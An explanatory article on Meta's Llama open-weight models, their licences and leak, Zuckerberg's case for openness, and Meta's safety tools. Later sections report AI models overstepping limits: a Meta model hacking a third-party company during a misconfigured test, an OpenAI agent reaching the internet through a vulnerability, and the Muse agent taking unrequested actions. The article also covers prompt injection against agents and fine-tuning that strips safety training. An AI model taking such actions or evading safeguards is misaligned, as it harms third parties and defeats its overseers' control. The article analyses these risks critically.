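# Meta's Llama Releases and Mark Zuckerberg's Case for Open-Weight AI

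## What Meta released from 2023 to 2024, and on what terms

Llama is a family of large language models (programs that write text by predicting one word after another) from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta released four generations between February 2023 and July 2024: LLaMA, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. It let people download the models themselves, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered their best models only through a website or a paid interface. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the practice in an open letter in July 2024, arguing that it makes AI safer and shares its benefits more fairly. Meta turned to closed models in 2025 and 2026, and since August 2026 it has again released some models for download while keeping others closed.

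### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A user who downloads a model gets its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Engineers also call them parameters, and the "70B" in a model's name means 70 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. A model is open-weight if people can download its weights, whatever the licence allows and whether or not the developer publishes the training data. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's machines, and people can use the model only through the developer's products or a paid interface.

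Outsiders can build on a finished model in two main ways. Fine-tuning means training it further on new data to change its behaviour, for instance to make it follow instructions or stop refusing certain requests. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Distillation requires only those outputs, not the stronger model's weights, so the Llama licences cover it in a separate clause.

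The developer of a closed model can patch it, ban a user or switch it off, but the developer of an open-weight model loses these options over any copy that has been downloaded. Whoever has the weights can copy them, edit them and run them offline. Under Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024), a user who breaks the terms can lose the licence and must then delete the model. But Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* tells developers that the company cannot see their inputs or outputs unless they share or publish them, so enforcement depends on someone reporting the breach and the user then complying. Withdrawing a model also has little effect. Meta no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B through its own download page and points people to a successor, but copies downloaded earlier still work.

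### LLaMA and the leak

Meta restricted access to its first Llama models. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, offered four sizes (7B, 13B, 33B and 65B) under a noncommercial licence. Meta said it would approve applicants from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories case by case "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

Meta trained fairly small models on more text than was usual, which costs more up front but makes the models cheaper to run. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) describe training the two smaller models on 1.0 trillion tokens (pieces of words) and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. They used only public sources and listed the percentage drawn from each. Two thirds came from the web archive Common Crawl, and the rest came from other sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub, books and scientific papers. LLaMA 13B ran on a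 single graphics processor and beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, on most benchmarks. LLaMA 65B was competitive with DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, though it scored a few points below both on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. The models did not have the heavy fine-tuning that had made ChatGPT usable by the public.

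The restriction to approved researchers lasted about a week. The following Friday, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, copies spread quickly by torrent, a method for sharing files directly between users. Meta did not deny the leak. In VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a Meta spokesperson said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the release strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness". Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices, according to Fortune (2023).

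On 20 March Meta (2023) tried to get copies taken down by sending GitHub, the main site for sharing code, a copyright notice against a repository called llama-dl, which Meta said was hosting the model or helping people to download it. GitHub applied the notice to that repository and all its offshoots, 403 in total, which had accumulated in two and a half weeks. The notice could not remove the torrents.

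Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still relatively closed to the public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. The newsletter item *Runaway LLaMA* made a similar point about researchers. A Stanford team had fine-tuned LLaMA into an instruction-following model called Alpaca and withheld its weights while talking to Meta, but less scrupulous people could use the leaked file as they liked.

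In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and the senior Republican of a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak, asking nine questions and giving Meta nine days to reply (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked what assessment Meta had made, before release, of the risk that LLaMA would reach people it had not approved. They also asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done since the leak to track misuse, and whether it had considered giving researchers access through an interface or a sandbox on its own machines. The senators asked, too, whether Meta had any policy on when a model is too capable to be made public.

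The senators granted that wide access lets more people find and fix flaws, and that concentrating AI expertise in a few firms could entrench those firms. Their evidence of harm was thin. Their main example was that LLaMA wrote a note impersonating someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. But this compared a finished product with a raw model that nobody had yet trained to refuse anything, so it is weak evidence about open weights. They argued more convincingly that developers can update a centralised model when abuse appears, whereas a released one "will always be available to bad actors". VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach".

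### Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter, Meta stopped approving researchers individually and opened Llama 2 to commercial use. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes models with 7B, 13B and 70B parameters, each trained on 2.0 trillion tokens and also available in a chat version fine-tuned for dialogue and safety. Meta also trained a 34B model but held it back because there was not enough time for sufficient red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The LLaMA paper had itemised its sources of training data, but *Llama 2* described them as "a new mix of publicly available online data" and noted that none of the data came from Meta's own products.

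Llama 2 70B was close to GPT-3.5, the closed model behind the free ChatGPT, on some tests and well behind on others. It scored 68.9 on MMLU, against 70.0 for GPT-3.5, and 56.8 against 57.1 on school mathematics problems, but only 29.9 against 48.1 on writing code. GPT-4, also closed, was far ahead on all three, with 86.4, 92.0 and 67.0.

Two clauses in the licence protected Meta's commercial position. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Because the clause counted users only in that month, it applied to a handful of existing large companies and not to start-ups that grew later. The second clause barred everyone from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, including by distilling it into a rival. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI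 company Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) he thought Meta had done some competitive research and wanted "a little bit of control".

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 in two sizes, 8B and 70B, and kept both clauses in its terms. The main change was the training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper by Meta's Llama team, reports training on about 15 trillion tokens, more than seven times as many as for Llama 2. Its benchmark results are all for the versions Meta released three months later, so they are only a rough guide to the April models. The later 70B model scored 83.6 on MMLU, compared with 70.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 85.1 for GPT-4.

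Those later versions, Llama 3.1, came out on 23 July 2024, together with a much larger model of 405 billion parameters. All three could take in up to 128,000 tokens at once. Llama 3.1 405B was the first Llama to stand level with the leading closed models, or nearly so:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
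| HumanEval (writing code) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

These are Meta's own measurements. The 405B beat the GPT-4 version on all four tests and usually trailed the two newer models by a few points. Based on the published scores, the programmer Simon Willison also placed it in the GPT-4 class on release day and called it competitive with both newer rivals (Willison 2024, *Introducing Llama 3.1*). Models have long since surpassed all these scores, but in the summer of 2024 they were close to the frontier, the highest capability then available. Meta published its safety test results at the same time.

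Meta also changed the licence between April and July. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (kemitchell, 2024) shows that Meta deleted the ban on using Llama to improve other language models but kept the 700-million-user limit. Developers could now generate training data with the 405B and distil it into their own models, as long as any such model they distributed had a name beginning with "Llama". Meta had similarly used the 405B to improve its two smaller Llama 3.1 models.

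### What it takes to build one, and what it takes to run one

A common rule of thumb, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies to a long list of open models, puts the arithmetic operations needed to train a model at about

6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is there because each token costs roughly two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and about four more when the training program works out how to correct each weight. For Llama 3.1 405B:

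6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

which matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The same sum for the largest model of each generation shows how steep the climb was.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
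| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

By this count, training the 405B model took about 45 times as much compute as training Llama 2 70B. Meta gives the figure as "almost 50×". Part of the difference may be because Meta's later paper lists 1.8 trillion training tokens for Llama 2, while the original paper lists 2.0 trillion.

Meta trained LLaMA 65B in about three weeks on 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Llama 2 70B took 1.7 million chip-hours on A100s. At the same speed per chip, Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 78 million chip-hours, or more than four years on the cluster that trained the first LLaMA. Meta used over 16,000 of the faster H100 chips, according to its launch announcement, circulated as *Meta has released and open-sourced Llama 3.1 in three different sizes*. Few organisations outside the largest technology companies had a comparable cluster in 2024.

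The computation needed for training rises in proportion to the number of tokens, so fine-tuning the 405B on ten million tokens takes less than a millionth of the computation of the original run. Running the model mostly depends on having enough memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill 810 gigabytes and need at least eleven 80-gigabyte data-centre chips, or fewer if the user compresses the weights and accepts some loss of quality. A university department or a mid-sized company can rent that many. The 8B model needs 16 gigabytes, and Willison expected it to run comfortably on consumer machines.

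Touvron and colleagues argued that releasing Llama 2 would benefit others by sparing them the 3.3 million chip-hours Meta had used to train it. That is true, but the releases spread the ability to use and alter a frontier-class model much more widely than the ability to make one. People who build on Llama still depend on Meta, or another company with a comparable budget, for the next generation.

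### The quarrel over "open source"

Meta and Zuckerberg have usually called these models open source. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of the term for software, objected within days of the Llama 2 launch. Its definition bars licences from discriminating against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. The organisation's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* argues that the Llama 2 licence breaks both rules, because it excludes some companies by size and its acceptable use policy rules out whole areas of work. The organisation described Meta's offering as "resources available to some users under some conditions".

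The Initiative objects to use restrictions, even in a policy that forbids such things as terrorism and fraud, because nobody can know in advance where a technology will prove valuable. The Linux kernel ended up in medical devices and rockets because no licence prevented it. Meta's policy also forbids use in operating critical infrastructure and in work with controlled substances, where a language model might do a lot of good. Even a requirement to follow the law becomes complicated when laws conflict or are unjust.

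The Register's *Metas Llama 2 is not open source* (2023) was blunter, accusing Meta of "open source washing" a proprietary model and quoting the investor Erica Brescia, who asked how Meta and its launch partner Microsoft could justify the label. The Open Source Initiative's later post, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, extended the organisation's verdict to Llama 3 and its successors. It cited the Free Software Foundation's finding that the 3.1 licence denies users the freedom to run the model for any purpose. The post overstates one restriction when it says the newer licences exclude anyone in the European Union from using the model. Meta applies that exclusion only to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from Llama 3.2 onward.

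In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI. It keeps the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, and adds that developers must give details of their training data. Meta disagreed. In a statement reproduced in Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024), a spokesperson said "There is no single open source AI definition" and added that older definitions do not capture the complexity of modern models. That is a fair reply on training data, where AI practice does differ from software practice. It does not answer the original complaint, because a cap on users and a list of forbidden fields would also disqualify an ordinary program from being open source. Meta is more careful in its FAQ than in its publicity. It answers the question of whether Llama models are open source by saying that they come under "a bespoke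 commercial license".

The "open source" label matters legally in Europe because the EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some paperwork, such as documentation for companies that build on them. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the exemption applies only if the licence allows unrestricted access, use, modification and distribution, and the provider does not make money from the model. On a plain reading, the Llama licences would not qualify.

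## Zuckerberg's argument, premise by premise

Zuckerberg had reason to keep using the term "open source", because his case for releasing Llama draws on the history of open-source software, above all the free operating system Linux. He made the case in a letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", published on 23 July 2024, the day Llama 3.1 came out.

### Linux, and who gains

In Zuckerberg's account, the big technology companies once invested heavily in their own closed versions of the Unix operating system, and few people imagined that anything else could match them. Developers took up Linux because they could modify it and it cost less. As more people worked on it, it became more capable and more secure than its closed rivals, and it now underlies cloud computing and most phones. He expected AI to develop the same way.

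Zuckerberg argues that open models give developers control, because they can fine-tune or distil a model to suit their needs and no supplier can later change it or its terms. They can also keep sensitive data on their own machines. He says they save money too, and put the cost of running Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware at roughly half that of using GPT-4o. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by 25 researchers, one of them at Meta, supports the points about control and privacy. But it adds that developers of open models rarely see how people use them, and so lose feedback that closed developers use to improve theirs. Programmers who fix Linux can send their fixes back to the common version, but nobody has an equally settled way to merge thousands of separately fine-tuned Llamas.

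Zuckerberg argued that releasing Llama openly would make Meta more independent. He complained that Apple, through the iPhone, limits what Meta can build and takes a cut of its revenue, and he did not want to depend on another company's platform again. If outside developers made Llama the industry standard, Meta would get their tools and improvements too. Meta also earns its money from advertising, so giving a model away costs it less than it would cost a company that sells access. Zuckerberg suggested that closed developers' warnings about open models might reflect their business interests. Meta's argument could reflect its own interests too, since free models put financial pressure on its competitors, and California's SB 1047 and other pending bills would have limited what it could release. TIME called the letter "a deft political move".

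For everyone else, Zuckerberg promised wider access to AI's benefits and less power in the hands of a few companies. Kapoor and colleagues agree in part. They argue that open weights let more people decide what a model may do and help competition among companies that build products on models. Open weights do much less for competition among companies that train frontier models, because few can afford to train them.

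The letter also contains predictions that later events could check:

- Future Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry, starting in 2025.
- Llama 3.1 would mark the point at which most developers began to use mainly open models.
- AI would stay so competitive that giving away any one model would not cost Meta a large advantage.
- Governments would conclude that supporting open source was in their interest.

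### Unintended harm and wide scrutiny

Zuckerberg's safety case distinguishes unintended harm from intended harm. Unintended harm is harm that nobody running the system meant to cause, such as bad health advice or, in more speculative scenarios, a system that copies itself or pursues a goal to humanity's detriment. He thinks this covers most of what people fear from AI. He argues that open models should be safer in this respect because anyone can examine them, and that open-source software has historically been more secure for the same reason.

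Kapoor and colleagues note that outside researchers need weights for several kinds of safety and security work, and that closed developers hamper this work when they retire old models or filter their outputs. But weights are harder to inspect than source code. A programmer can spot a mistake by reading a line of Linux, while nobody can read 405 billion numbers that way, so outsiders learn mostly by testing. To trace a bias to its origin, they would also need the training data, which Meta has not published. Access to the weights also doesn't guarantee that anyone will scrutinize them.

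A bigger problem with the Linux analogy is that some users of a flawed model won't want the fix. When somebody finds a flaw in Linux, maintainers publish a fix, and most users install it because the flaw puts them at risk. This can also work for models whose users mean well. A clinic whose chatbot gives bad advice, for example, has every reason to switch to a corrected version. But if the flaw is something a malicious user wants, such as skill at writing malware, that user will keep the old copy, which Meta cannot recall. Users can also remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning. Kapoor and colleagues point out that customers have done the same to closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning, but those developers can withdraw the service.

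### Intended harm and the search engine

On intentional harm, Zuckerberg wrote that models learn from information already on the internet. He argued that people should therefore ask whether a model enables more harm than information they could quickly find through Google.

The question is sensible, and people warning about open models had often skipped it. Kapoor and colleagues call the answer marginal risk, meaning how much open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technology such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, bioweapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most past studies did not clearly measure marginal risk. They judged this risk low in some cases, such as automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but they did so in February 2024, long before models began breaking into companies'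 systems during tests.

A full assessment takes six steps in their framework, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises:

1. Specify the threat: who would do what, and to whom.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what releasing the weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
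6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Zuckerberg's comparison addresses existing risk and points to the evidence needed on added risk, but it leaves out defences. A model might make fraudulent messages only slightly more convincing than templates found online. The added harm may be small if banks already catch most of the resulting transfers, but large if the messages get past the filters banks rely on. A search engine also cannot answer follow-up questions or work out why an attempt failed. To measure that difference, researchers have to give some people the model and others only the internet, then compare how far each group gets with the same task. Meta ran such tests before releasing Llama 3.1.

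In 2024 neither critics of open models nor Meta's supporters had good evidence for their view of how much risk the models added, yet a company has to judge that risk correctly before it releases the weights. Each new model is also compared with existing technology, which includes the models people have already downloaded, so a series of releases could each add a little risk and together add a lot.

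### Larger actors checking smaller ones

Zuckerberg accepted that individuals might one day use AI to devise new harms that they couldn't find through a search engine. He argued that a balance of power would limit this risk. If everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to hold bad actors in check. He gave Meta's social networks as an example, where the company's stronger AI systems stop threats from people using weaker ones.

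This assumes that more computing power makes for a better defence. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that with catastrophic dangers "offense needs only to get lucky once", while defence has to succeed every time. Some arithmetic shows the force of this. If defenders independently stop 99 of every 100 attacks on average, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks gets through is

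1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Whether that matters depends on how much damage one success can do. Zuckerberg's example works because a social network can tolerate a few scam accounts that slip past its filters, but it is a poor guide to biological weapons. Miotti said a virus can kill within days, while a treatment may take years to deploy, and extra computing power does not remove the delays of trials and manufacturing.

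The argument also assumes that the larger actors are well-intentioned. "Not all 'large actors' are benevolent," Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told TIME. He expected the most authoritarian states to use models like Llama to entrench their power. He added that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation are a far greater threat to countries with new institutions and few resources. A foreign attacker may have more computing power than the government of such a country, and by Zuckerberg's reasoning the attacker would then have the advantage.

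### China, theft and the two militaries

In the last step of his argument, Zuckerberg claimed that closing American models would not keep them from China, because China is good at espionage, most technology companies have weak security, and a model's weights fit on a thumb drive. He concluded that if all models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the best systems, while start-ups and universities would go without.

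Miotti retorted that Zuckerberg "admits that advanced AI technology is easily stolen by hostile actors", and proposes "to just give it to them for free". Theft takes time, can fail, and may give the weights to only one intelligence service, whereas a public release gives them to every laboratory, company and police force in China. Zuckerberg's premise that models are easily stolen supports better security at least as well as it supports openness. His stronger point is that closing models would certainly deprive honest users of them but might not deprive the Chinese state.

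Evidence of Chinese military interest appeared within months. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters on a June 2024 paper by six researchers from three institutions. Two of the institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had fine-tuned a 13B Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and informing operational decisions, and planned to explore its use in strategic planning and command. Reuters identified the base model as Llama 2 but gave the release date of the first LLaMA, which also came in a 13B version. If the researchers used the first LLaMA, they used a model that Meta had never offered to the public.

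How much they gained is uncertain. The paper rated ChatBIT above some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not define performance or specify whether the tool was in use. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities. Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta and a co-author of the marginal-risk paper, called ChatBIT's 100,000 military dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That comparison is misleading, because the researchers were fine-tuning a model that Meta had already trained. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, took the demonstrations more seriously, judging them apparently successful. Pomfret and Pang also found a paper from a state aviation company on using Llama 2 to train electronic-warfare strategies, and another paper on using Llama in policing.

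Meta replied that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised. Its acceptable use policy did forbid military uses, but such a ban restrains only people who respect licences, and those included the American armed forces and their suppliers. Within days Meta made Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, named Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among the partners. Oracle was using Llama to help technicians repair aircraft, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it for tasks such as planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities.

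Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that some open model would become a world standard, as Linux had, and that democracies would be better off if it was American. This is a better argument than the claim that rivals would steal closed models anyway, because it holds even though rivals will use the model. The benefit comes from everyone else using an American model, but that doesn't make the rivals' use any less harmful.

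### What Zuckerberg changed in 2026

By July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". He returned to the subject on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay about superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability. He still based his case for safety on a balance of power. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court while in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He argued similarly that one person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but that systems would be more secure if everyone had those skills. He told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others raise.

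In 2024 Zuckerberg wanted to distribute weights that people could run themselves, but in 2026 he mainly wants to distribute personal agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. Meta would provide these agents free or cheaply to billions of people, with open models in a supporting role. An agent on Meta's servers gives its user abilities but leaves Meta in control of the model. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI matters for defence against hacking, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI systems designed by Meta (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

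Zuckerberg's main new argument is that no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people want incompatible things and any one system would have to put some values above others. He concludes that many agents should serve many people and check one another, and that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to keep powerful models to themselves. The premise about values is hard to dispute, but it does not settle whether anyone can control such systems, because having rivals does not make an agent safer if it ignores its own user's wishes.

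Zuckerberg is less sure about biology. He admits that history offers little guide to the risk, wants tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of treatments, and says that society should adjust "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". A company can follow that policy with a model it hosts, but if it has released the weights, people will already have copies by the time it adjusts.

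He also wants distillation to stay lawful, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". The Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models, and Anthropic had accused one, DeepSeek, of doing so. Until July 2024, Meta's own licences also restricted distillation.

Zuckerberg also warns that delaying American releases by even a month could help foreign rivals, since a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". He concedes that a longer lead might leave time to make a model safer, and proposes giving the government unfinished versions during training so that it can secure critical systems early. If short leads matter this much, then any delay a rival suffers by having to steal a model instead of downloading it also matters, which is in tension with his 2024 argument about theft.

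In the essay's clearest concession, Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone on deploying superintelligence. He says Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This is a formal check, but he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, and a founder with a majority of the votes can replace the directors.

### Control of the agents themselves

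Zuckerberg concedes that the balance could fail if an AI system learned to improve itself. Such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of power, he writes, and so outweigh everyone else combined. At that ratio, a system with 1% of the world's computing power would have the equivalent of 100 units, against 99 for everyone else. His remedy is for several labs to stay competitive in self-improving AI while directing most of their computing power to people's own goals. This works only if the efficiency gains quickly reach that computing power, because without them even a 99% share would be too small.

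Chan and Ortutay reported that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, questioned why Meta thought that it or anyone "could control something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable" when AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies.

Meta had disclosed its case on 5 August, five days before the essay. Irregular, an outside company Meta had hired, was running a cybersecurity test on the model. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular had misconfigured the test and left the model with internet access, and that the model then exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. The Information, citing unnamed sources, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had launched in July with a paid tier for developers, and reported that it had altered the victim's internal environment. According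 to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), Irregular told the Associated Press that the cause was a test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive later said the company had corrected the error the same day.

The model attacked a real company, but according to Meta it did not break out of a sealed environment to do so. In a similar case at OpenAI, an agent got onto the internet by itself through an unknown vulnerability. In a letter to Zuckerberg, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) did not distinguish between the two cases when she wrote of models' "successful efforts" to gain unauthorised access. She asked more relevant questions about when Meta noticed, what instructions the model had, whether Meta had reduced its safeguards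 for the test, and whether anyone was watching in real time. Meta promised a report after its investigation.

The incident is poor evidence against open weights, since the model was closed and the test set-up was partly to blame. It is stronger evidence against Zuckerberg's confidence about control. He argues that people will not trust agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinise them, developers must have solved alignment. Alignment is the problem of making AI pursue the goals its users intend. But people often adopt products before anyone has found or fixed the faults. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that in November 2026, while Meta was heavily promoting its Muse agent, employees raised concerns about actions that nobody had asked it to take. They feared that it might be mixing up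 conversations from different accounts and exposing private data.

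## Meta's safety tools and release rules

Meta can fix faults that employees find in the Muse agent because the agent runs on Meta's servers. A downloaded model's safeguards, however, have to work without Meta's help.

### Which safeguards survive a download

Three safeguards can limit the misuse of Meta's models. Meta trains the models to refuse harmful requests, and what they learn becomes part of their weights. Whoever runs a model can add filters that check its inputs and outputs. Meta can also decide not to release a model's weights.

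Anyone who downloads a Llama model gets its safety training along with the weights, and can alter that training. They get no filter unless they install one. Meta can't take back weights once it has published them, and withholding them works only as long as nobody steals them.

Meta's public case has relied heavily on the filters. In March 2024, Meta told the US government that combining its filter Llama Guard with its models would "increase safety at the system level" (Meta, 2024). Zuckerberg claimed in his letter that Llama used with such tools would probably be safer than closed models. Meta's *Open Source*, a page about Llama 3.1, describes a set of these safeguards that developers can adapt to their own products.

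### How Llama Guard works

Llama Guard is a guard model, a separate language model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe how they made it at Meta by fine-tuning the 7B version of Llama 2. The deployer, meaning whoever runs the chatbot, sends it a block of text with four parts:

1. An instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's replies.
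2. A list of harm categories, with a description of what each one covers. Meta's own list has six: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning.
3. The conversation.
4. The format for the answer.

Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is "unsafe", it adds the codes of the categories that the message violates.

In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The right answer is "safe" when the instruction is to judge the user, whose question breaks no rule on the list, and "unsafe", with the code for criminal planning, when the instruction is to judge the chatbot. The deployer's software can then block the reply without flagging the user.

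Deployers can use the probability that Llama Guard gives to "unsafe" as its first word as a score between 0 and 1. If the tiger reply scores 0.8, a deployer who blocks everything above 0.5 will stop it, but one who blocks only above 0.9 will let it through. A homework helper for children might use a lower cut-off than a tool for crime novelists.

To build a small training set, Inan and colleagues took opening messages from an Anthropic dataset and had an internal Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team labelled 13,997 of these pairs, and the researchers trained on three quarters of them and kept the rest for testing. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about self-harm. During training, the researchers sometimes removed the violated categories from an example's list and changed its label to "safe". This taught the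 model to apply only the categories it was given, so a deployer can change the policy by editing the list.

Meta's researchers compared Llama Guard with other moderation tools using the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that the tool flags. If a tool flags 100 messages, 90 of them correctly, and misses another 30 unsafe ones, its precision is 90% and its recall is 75%. Lowering the cut-off score for flagging messages catches more unsafe ones but usually flags more safe ones too. The area summarizes this trade-off across all cut-offs. A perfect tool gets 1, and a tool that scored messages at random would get roughly the share of unsafe messages in the test, about 0.5 for Meta's own data.

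| Tool | Meta's test, prompts | Meta's test, replies | OpenAI's test | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's own test is weak evidence that it is the better tool, because Meta's staff labelled that test using the same categories they had used to train it. Perspective, which Google built to moderate online comments, has no category for weapons or self-harm. ToxicChat is a fairer comparison because it consists of real conversations that none of the three tools had trained on, and Llama Guard's lead there was much smaller. On OpenAI's test, Llama Guard took the lead, with a score of 0.872, after the researchers added two to four examples of each category to its instructions.

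Inan and colleagues warn that all the data they used to fine-tune Llama Guard was in English. They also note that, because Llama Guard is itself a language model, cleverly worded text might cause it to stop following its instructions.

Meta rebuilt Llama Guard as it released new Llama models. It built Llama Guard 2 (April 2024) on Llama 3 8B. Llama Guard 3 (July 2024), built on Llama 3.1 8B, covered eight languages and added a category for misuse of code-running tools. Llama Guard 4 (April 2025) has 12 billion parameters and checks images as well as text.

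LlamaFirewall, also from 2025, is designed to protect agents, which read web pages and emails as they work. An attacker can plant instructions in this material to redirect the agent, which is called prompt injection. LlamaFirewall screens incoming text for such instructions, has another model check whether the agent's reasoning has strayed from the user's request, and scans any code the agent writes for security flaws. In Meta's own test on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks, planted instructions worked 17.6% of the time without these defences and 1.75% with the first two in place, though the agent also completed fewer of its proper tasks. Meta still used LlamaFirewall in its own deployments in April 2026, according to its release rules from that month, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

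All of these tools work only if the deployer chooses to use them. A bank that builds a customer-service bot on Llama will probably install a filter, because the bank would suffer if the bot misbehaved. But Llama runs just as well without Llama Guard, and someone who downloads it to do harm can leave the filter out. The developer of a closed model runs the filter on its own machines, where users cannot switch it off. Zuckerberg's claim may therefore be true for the bank, but it does not address the risk of deliberate misuse.

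### Safeguards inside the weights

Researchers have found that fine-tuning can remove the safety training from open-weight models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* reports that thousands of versions without safeguards are already on Hugging Face.

Defenders of open weights reply that developers can keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no such knowledge for fine-tuning to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9B models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, they then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more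 than ten times as much of this text as models with safeguards added after training.

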